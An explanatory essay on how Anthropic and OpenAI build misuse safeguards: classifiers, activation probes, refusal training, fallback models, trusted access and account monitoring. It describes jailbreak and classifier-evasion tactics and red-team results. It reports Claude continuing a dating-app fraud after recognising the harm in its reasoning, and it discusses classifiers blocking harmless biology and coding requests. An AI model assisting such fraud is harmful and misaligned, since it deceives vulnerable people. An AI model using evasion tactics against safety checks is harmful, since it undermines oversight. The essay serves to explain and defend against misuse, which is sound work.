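# Classifiers and trusted access: the shared design of AI misuse safeguards

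## What problem are these safeguards meant to solve?

AI misuse safeguards are measures developers take to stop people from using AI models to cause serious harm. They matter most for large general-purpose models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Developers worry most about biology, because of biological weapons, and cybersecurity ("cyber"), because of attacks on computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, guard their strongest systems in much the same way. Both train their models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate automated checks on inputs and outputs, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and relax some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have verified.

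These safeguards are meant to prevent the most harmful misuse of AI, not every bad use. In 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. Even the worst requests are hard to catch, because they often look like ordinary work.

### Dual use

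Knowledge or help is dual use when it serves both legitimate work and attacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) includes live vaccines as a harmless example from biology, since scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. For cyber, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something it should not. A programmer may want to repair the flaw and a thief with someone else's code may want to use it to break in, but the request and the correct answer are the same in both cases.

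A developer could block a whole subject. Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for the general public, with almost all biology queries blocked. People who wanted help with a lab result or a biology course got an answer from a weaker model, and professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research. Anthropic knew this would frustrate them, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. In cybersecurity, a blanket refusal would also prevent people who repair software from using the model for that work.

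Answering every request becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Anthropic says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of such flaws.

The concern is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what other sources already provide. Uplift changes as other tools improve, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, but the same ability adds none today because every scanner already detects it. Uplift also depends on the user. *Risky Business*,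 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, cites OpenAI's distinction between teaching a beginner to handle dangerous biological material and helping an expert work more easily with known threats.

### How safeguards fail

A safeguard can block or divert a harmless request, which is called a false positive, or it can let a dangerous request through. Some users work hard to cause the second error with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one behaviour, which may be fairly innocuous. Developers fear universal jailbreaks far more. These work across most dangerous requests in a domain, whereas a serious attack usually takes several steps and a narrow jailbreak is unlikely to cover them all.

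Developers use red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system, to find such weaknesses early. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that biology red teams are hard to staff because people who are good at breaking models often cannot tell whether a biology answer is dangerous, while biologists seldom know how to break models. OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

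The two kinds of error trade off against each other. A developer can deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, known as the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledged that no model is likely ever to be fully proof against jailbreaks. Its stated goal at launch was to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

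### Hosted and open-weight models

That goal assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers controlled by the developer or a partner cloud company. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can check it, block it, or connect it to an account, and can tighten the rules months after release.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer sees none of the requests and has no account to ban. A user can leave out any classifier that came with the download. The effects of refusal training remain in the parameters, but a skilled user can remove them with further training.

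Open-weight models also affect the case for safeguards on hosted models, because the uplift a hosted model provides is measured against a baseline that includes what open-weight models can do. In February 2026, OpenAI expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and gave this as a reason to get its own best tools to defenders first.

### The four layers

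In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The model can also refuse only part of a request. For dual-use biology, OpenAI decided in 2025 that the general public should get high-level explanations without the step-by-step detail a novice would need.

A classifier is a separate automated system that checks whether a request or answer is dangerous and can block it. On Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers the flagged request instead, which is called fallback.

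Account-level monitoring covers a user's activity across many requests and can lead to a warning, a limit or a ban. It needs stored data, so in June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models. It later let some business customers use a newer model, Fable 5.1, without retention until a system that keeps the data in the customer's own storage was ready.

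Trusted access loosens some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Developers offer it because they can rarely tell from the text of a request who is asking and with whose permission.

Anthropic stacks the layers because each has gaps and an attacker has to get through all of them. But the gaps can overlap. A request whose purpose is well disguised may get past both the model and the classifier, leaving only the layers that deal with the person to stop the misuse.

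### One request, two users

Suppose a student on a security course and a member of a software company's in-house testing team each give the model the same program and ask it to find the security flaws and write code that proves the worst one is real. Under Anthropic's rules as of October 2026, the two users are treated differently before the model reads either request.

The student has an ordinary paid account and uses Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic has approved the tester's employer for exploit development through its *Cyber Verification Program*, so the tester uses Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. The student could apply too, but individuals qualify only for a lower level of approval, which covers checking flaws but not building exploits.

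The classifiers come next. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, so they should block the student's request because of its second half. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens after a block. By default, the system reruns the request on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, tells the student about the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The student can then drop the demand for proof and ask only about the flaws. The tester's request should pass because the tester's approval changes what the classifiers block.

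Whichever model receives the request can still decline it. Refusal training probably won't stop either user, because nothing in their wording is plainly malicious. If either of them mentioned a plan to extort money from the program's owner, the tester's approval wouldn't help, because Anthropic prohibits extortion, and any request with stated malicious intent, at every level of access. The model may also refuse some permitted work, and Anthropic warns approved users about this.

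Monitoring is the slowest layer. One question about one program is weak evidence of misuse. But if the student's account sent the same request about dozens of other people's programs, and reworded it after every block, the pattern could lead to a ban even though each message looked like homework. The tester is also monitored. The programme generally requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

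Some users who are blocked later gain approval. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The error message linked to the verification programme, and Helton was approved for dual-use security work a few days after registering.

### Why stronger models get stronger safeguards

Most of these safeguards would be unnecessary for a weak model, because blocking its answers annoys users and protects nobody if an attacker could get the same information from a search engine. Developers therefore publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to defined levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. For example, OpenAI's framework has a "High" level in biology for a model that could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical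 threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 with the same kind of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a given level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original version also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Such a rule binds a company before it has a finished product to sell. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop its classifiers.

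The risk these safeguards address is hard to measure. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so in practice a model met the threshold if the company could not rule out a high risk. This is a sensible reason for caution but, as Anthropic admitted, a weak argument for persuading anyone else to act.

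Safety frameworks can also address misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate pathways to harm, one through malicious users and the other through the model's own unauthorised actions, and has separate protections for each. The case for misuse safeguards depends only on a model being able to do dangerous things and some people being willing to ask it to, so a company that thinks misalignment is far-fetched can still want them. A perfectly obedient model would be worse in this respect, because it would help a criminal as readily as anyone else.

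### How biology and cyber differ

Biological attacks are rare, but one success could be catastrophic, so safeguards have very little room for error. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that 99% accuracy would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection", with human monitors to catch whatever the automated systems missed. The possible attackers include governments. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

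Two things help defenders. An attacker still needs a laboratory and materials, although Anthropic points out that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard kits are lowering that barrier. OpenAI's research, as reported by NTI, suggests that an attacker would also need to ask a model questions repeatedly for weeks or months, which gives account monitoring time to detect the misuse.

Cyberattacks are constant and profitable, so Anthropic expects people with a financial motive to keep trying to get around its safeguards. Most individual attacks do far less damage than an epidemic would, so a safeguard that slows attackers and raises their costs is worth having even if some get past it. But defenders do much the same work as attackers. Professional testers break into systems, raise their privileges and write exploits, all with the owner's permission, and Anthropic accepts that only context separates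 their work from a crime. A block that is too broad also stops these defenders, which leaves software less secure.

Anthropic's efforts to reduce false positives in 2026 went differently in biology and cyber. In biology, it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow everyday health and classroom questions. In its August tests, biology fallbacks on Fable 5 fell by about 85%, while professional research stayed blocked. Cyber requests are harder to separate this way because ordinary programming overlaps with security work. A stricter cyber classifier, announced for Fable 5 at the end of June, flagged more routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 later cut cyber false positives by 60%, but Anthropic attributed part of that drop to a rule change that let the model look for vulnerabilities.

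## How do input and output classifiers work?

A classifier usually has to produce its result while the model is still writing. Anthropic has published the fullest account of how to build one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version that checks requests and answers separately. Its successor, from January 2026, merges the two checks and costs far less to run. Anthropic trains both versions in much the same way, so the first is the easiest place to start.

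### Written rules and synthetic examples

Building a classifier begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into allowed and forbidden categories. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals, purify them and scale up their production. Allowed content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example that the model may provide a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

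The allowed categories are as important as the forbidden ones. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to flag harmless chemistry too, and Sharma and colleagues found that specifying what is permitted is essential for keeping false positives down.

A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, because an ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful examples. The helpful-only model wrote requests for every category, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removed any refusals.

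Real users' requests vary more than examples a machine generates by category, so the team translated the examples into other languages, paraphrased them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also used a model to generate new attacks. It then added harmless requests, which came from outside contractors and not from users' conversations.

With this method, a developer can change what a classifier blocks by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining it. Anthropic made this kind of change in 2026 when it rewrote the biology rules for Fable 5, and the new rules let everyday health and classroom questions through.

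### Checking the request, then the answer

The first version used two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further on one narrow task). The input classifier reads the whole request inside a template that describes the task, and returns a verdict.

Checking the answer is harder, because chat products show an answer as the model writes it, and holding it back until it could be checked in full would delay every user. The output classifier therefore updates a score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. If the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

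This creates a problem in training, because each example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier has to score every token, including the harmless ones at the start. Sharma and colleagues began by comparing every token's score with the label, then gradually shifted during training to comparing only the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the classifier is used, because once the system has stopped an answer, no later text can offset that score. They didn't use it from the start because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

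The team then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. It measured false positives partly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The software that acts on a classifier's verdict can also fail. In one test of an early prototype, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One tester reported what looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to the bug.

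### What the first version achieved

That prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the improved version, the team added many more allowed categories, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Anthropic tested the improved classifiers with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased the compute needed to answer by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

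These results are good, but the classifier had a narrow task. When the team applied the same method to different rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. The 4.4% also comes from attacks that a program assembled in advance, which are easier to stop than a person who keeps adjusting after every block.

The two classifiers together stopped more attacks than the input classifier alone. On a sample of prompts human red teamers wrote for the prototype, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the refusal-trained model alone. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

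### Judging an answer beside its request

The first version's output classifier saw only the answer, so a user could try to get a dangerous answer that looked harmless on its own. For example, "double the second ingredient and leave it overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for making a toxin, and someone who had seen the question would know which.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit this gap and could also hide a request's meaning from the input classifier. Such attacks tend to make the model less competent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The researchers were not reassured, because the large difference between the two results suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy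 less.

An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It first reads the request alone, as an input classifier would. Then it checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes. The system stores the results of processing the request, so it doesn't have to repeat that work for each batch.

Surprisingly, the exchange classifier needed no special training. An ordinary input classifier worked when the team gave it both sides of the conversation. Red teamers found serious flaws less than half as often, although this comparison rests on only 13 flaws in the old system and two in the new one. The safeguard also became about 50% more expensive, because a larger model now had to read every answer instead of the small model used as the old output classifier.

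### A cheap check before an expensive one

Almost all traffic is harmless, and most of it obviously so. A cascade therefore saves money by running a cheap check on every exchange and sending only the suspicious ones to a more accurate, more expensive classifier.

The first classifier, which takes little compute, can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because the second classifier reviews each flagged exchange and lets the harmless ones through. Developers can therefore set the first threshold very low, so that few dangerous exchanges escape, and use a model that would be too inaccurate to block anyone by itself. However, an exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second, so the first stage limits how much the whole system can catch.

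In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units on every exchange and the second adds an average of 0.10. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran on every exchange.

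The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from switching to a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which alone cut compute threefold. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

### Reading the model's own activations

When a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses these to produce the next token. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations before the system discards them, as it normally would. The probe needs only a little arithmetic because the model has already done most of the computation.

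The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its estimate at token t that the exchange is harmful is:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at that token, joined together from all the model's layers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The sum inside the brackets, called a logit and written zₜ below, can be any number. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and higher logits mean greater suspicion.

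Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe on all the model's layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Smoothing

A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless text. To stop one such spike from triggering an alarm, the team averages the scores of the last M tokens during training. It used M = 16, so the smoothed score is:

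sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The average rises only when the probe finds signs of harm across a run of tokens. Windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens gave worse results. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because it then needs to store only one number between tokens.

#### The softmax-weighted loss

The probe has the same training problem as the first output classifier. It must score every token, but each training exchange has only one label. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one stays harmless and the other gives weapon instructions. If every token counts equally in training, the shared opening is labelled harmless once and harmful once, and the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of harm when the score should be near zero.

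The team solved this by changing how much each token counts. In training, a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction was, and the training process adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss for one exchange is:

L = Σₜ vₜ · ℓ(y, σ(sₜ)), where vₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The term ℓ is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability, which grows steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. The new part is vₜ, token t's share of the total weight. A softmax sets these shares, giving most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring token, while a very large τ spreads it almost evenly across all tokens. The team used τ = 1.

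Suppose the smoothed score is −3 at two points in an exchange and +3 at a third. The first two points then get about 0.25% of the weight each, and the third gets about 99.5%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on its harmless opening add almost nothing to the probe's penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm and brings nearly the full penalty. This is deliberately severe because one false alarm is enough to interrupt an answer in live use.

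#### How good the probe is

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attempts by red teamers to get dangerous information. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and the probe that combined them worked best, letting through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the earlier cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as its second-stage classifier, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

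Nobody designed those recorded attacks to beat this probe, though, so a live attacker would probably do better. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a problem for a biology safeguard.

The probe works best when combined with a separate classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average using the same attacks on which they reported the result, which could overstate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that attackers find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its output. The experiments provide weaker evidence for this claim than for the claim that the probe and the classifier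 complement each other.

### The final system and its costs

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, the probe might give a logit of 2, equivalent to an 88% chance of harm. If the classifier gives −3, a strong indication that the exchange is harmless, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. That is slightly on the harmless side, so a low enough classifier score can outweigh a high probe score.

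Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored live traffic but Anthropic didn't act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious flaw.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The cost column gives the cost of the safeguard alone, with the old design set at 100%.

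| System | Cost of the safeguard, relative to the old design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system (probe, then probe and classifier together) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe cut the system's computation to about an eighth of what the cascade needed without it. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the classifiers of 2025. This last step also raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%, or about 14 more refusals per 100,000 exchanges, which is a small drawback given the computation saved.

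The old design's refusal rate in the table is 0.073%, far below the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured when they added classifiers to Claude. They used 5,000 conversations and a classifier for chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with broader rules and counted its refusals on production traffic during its first week. They also set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat conversations, whereas Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 5% false positives on single WildChat questions.

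Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about 32% if the baseline is the rebuilt version of the old design. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly.

### Why most stops are mistakes

Even at a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, most of the exchanges a classifier stops may be harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare.

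At the rates measured on Sonnet 4.5, the probe would escalate 55,000 of 1,000,000 exchanges (5.5%), and the system would stop 500 (0.05%). Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the stopped exchanges were dangerous, so this illustration assumes that 20 of the million were dangerous and that the system stopped 18 of them.

| Of 1,000,000 exchanges | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
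| Dangerous (assumed) | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 482 | 999,498 | 999,980 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18 of the 500 stops, or 3.6%, were correct, even though this imaginary classifier is excellent by most standards. It catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly stops about one harmless exchange in 2,000. But there are about 50,000 harmless exchanges for every dangerous one, so even this small error rate produces more false alarms than there are dangerous exchanges.

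The proportion of dangerous requests in the traffic, called the base rate, can change the share of stops that are correct even if the classifier stays the same. If 200 of the million exchanges were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the system would stop about 662 exchanges, and 27% of those stops would be correct. A classifier can therefore look much better in a test full of attacks than among ordinary users.

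The low base rate of misuse also means that developers shouldn't ban everyone who triggers a stop. If only a few per cent of stops are correct, most of the people banned would be innocent. For the same reason, the probe shouldn't be used as a blocker on its own. In this example, at most 20 of its 55,000 escalations could be correct, and blocking them all would stop about one harmless exchange in 18.

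### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more, but it originally divided the work between them differently. In July 2025 OpenAI described the monitor for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The first tier is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is about biology. Anything about biology goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that compares it with a written list of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it.

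That list separates three kinds of content. Weaponisation covers help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose might be to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. The monitor scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final output, so it can intervene at several points in one task.

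OpenAI published recall and precision figures for each tier. Recall is the share of target content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Find dangerous or high-risk content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

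OpenAI said it had prioritized recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses. The company tested the topic classifier on material resembling ordinary traffic, so its figures should be fairly realistic. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two recall figures would not give a valid overall catch rate. The 64.7% is also a poor guide to what share of blocks are correct in daily use, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

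A small classifier can filter by topic reliably because it is easier to decide whether a request is about biology than whether it is dangerous. But a topic filter sends nearly everything a working biologist writes to the second tier, whether or not it is suspicious. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm instead, which should let more routine biology through after the first check. Its probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests suggest that this advantage is smaller in practice.

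OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability and turned on the associated safeguards. By September 2026 the two companies' designs had become more similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that covers both biology and cyber. The first tier still sorts by topic, but some of its classifiers now read the model's activations, and a flag from any one of them sends the content to the second tier. There, a specially trained reasoning model classifies answers by threat category and blocks those that are high-risk.

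For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a check based on activations, which it first deployed with GPT-5.6. If the activation pattern suggests that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. OpenAI trains these activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Anthropic's probe also uses activations from the model it guards, so a developer that uses probes must do some new training for every release.

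OpenAI's monitor is also stricter than the model's training. For example, it can stop a general user from getting help with chained exploits or with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, even where the model would have answered. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, still had separate biology classifiers, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) examined the model with them on and off.

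### Blocking or falling back

The developer has to decide what the user gets when a classifier flags an exchange. The original Constitutional Classifiers stopped the answer, and OpenAI's monitor blocks answers it judges high-risk. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 respond instead.

Fallback makes false positives much less disruptive. In the example of 500 stops, a plain block leaves 482 harmless users without an answer. Fallback gives most of them one, and for an everyday question they may hardly notice that a weaker model wrote it.

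The 18 dangerous requests also go to the weaker model, so that model must either add little uplift or have good enough safeguards. This arrangement works when the developer is worried about something only its newest model can do, such as building an unusually difficult exploit. If the weaker model could already give serious help with a weapon and had weaker safeguards, blocking the requests would be safer.

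Falling back to a weaker model is also only a temporary solution. As models improve, today's strongest model will become the fallback, so a developer that keeps this arrangement will eventually need strong classifiers on it too.

### How the safety margin works

A classifier's threshold has to fall somewhere between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic's description of its cyber classifiers places ambiguous work, such as looking for vulnerabilities, in the middle and work such as building a chain of exploits at the dangerous end. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic blocked both groups, as well as a wide safety margin of requests that were probably harmless.

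Setting the threshold low leaves a margin for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores danger from 0 to 1 and that an exploit request would normally score 0.9. A jailbreak that disguises the request might lower its score to 0.4. The attack would get past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2, so with the lower threshold the attacker would need a much better disguise. However, the lower threshold also means that every harmless request scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 now triggers the classifier.

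A wide margin also makes some jailbreaks less useful to an attacker. A jailbreak that shifts the classifier's judgement only a little unlocks requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 as minor ones of this sort. More serious jailbreaks get past the margin entirely. The margin makes these harder to find, but it doesn't limit the damage once someone has found one.

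Because dangerous exchanges are rare, each further widening of the margin stops many more harmless exchanges than dangerous ones. In the example of a million exchanges, suppose Anthropic widened the margin until the system stopped 5,000 exchanges instead of 500 and caught all 20 dangerous ones. It would catch two more dangerous exchanges but also stop 4,498 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that to prevent an epidemic, but it is much harder to justify for a routine piece of malware.

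## What do refusal training and account monitoring add?

Classifiers miss some dangerous requests. The model may still decline them because of its refusal training, and account-level monitoring may later detect a pattern across many exchanges.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous document as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in later training, first by showing the model example conversations in which an assistant refuses dangerous requests and fully answers ordinary ones. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Eventually the model also refuses dangerous requests that were not among the examples.

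This means refusals take little extra compute, because no second system has to run. But to make them stricter or looser, a developer has to retrain the model, which may change other behaviour too. With a classifier, the developer can move a threshold instead.

In refusal training, the model learns to separate safe requests from dangerous ones using a limited set of examples. It learns how dangerous requests are usually worded as well as what makes them dangerous, so it may refuse a programmer who asks how to "kill" a frozen program and may help with a dangerous request phrased in an unfamiliar way. Refusing also conflicts with the rest of the training, which rewards the model for following instructions.

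Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a clear failure in which a China-based studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 of these profiles to talk to at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. It usually could not have detected the fraud, because no single conversation revealed it. But in a few cases Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, and continued anyway.

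Refusals can still remove the worst part of an operation. In another case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for a vaguer version without those names and continued the propaganda.

Refusal training is hard to assess separately because test results often cover the whole system. At Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the tester added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 also has classifiers, so the result doesn't show how often the model would have refused without them.

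### From flat refusals to partial answers

Older refusal training taught the model to either answer fully or refuse outright, mostly based on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for dual-use requests, where intent is often impossible to determine. Misjudging it can mean giving a malicious user a full answer or denying a legitimate user any help.

OpenAI adopted a new training method, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It trains the model to give more weight to the content of its answer than to the motive of the person asking, and to be as helpful as it can without including dangerous detail.

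A simplified example shows why this produces partial answers. Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. A complete set of dangerous instructions might get 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a total of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a total of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the risky steps might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a total of 0.6, so training makes the model more likely to answer this way.

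The model no longer has to guess the user's intent correctly, and a wrong guess gives away less. But it now has to judge how much detail is too much, which requires some expertise in the subject. A patient user could also collect harmless-looking pieces of information in separate conversations and combine them. The model can't prevent this if it sees only one of those conversations.

### What shows up only across requests

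Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from someone protecting the company, but together they may point to an attack.

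Real operations also involve a lot of routine work. Anthropic describes a Russia-based buyer who used Claude to obtain goods with military uses in ways meant to get around European trade controls. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches all looked mundane. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes covert influence accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and extract usernames, and also to format data for worksheets, a request no sensible classifier would block.

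Monitoring can also detect repeated probing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Even a classifier that blocks 99% of them would let a few through, and the attacker needs only one. A system that tracks the whole series can suspend the account before one succeeds.

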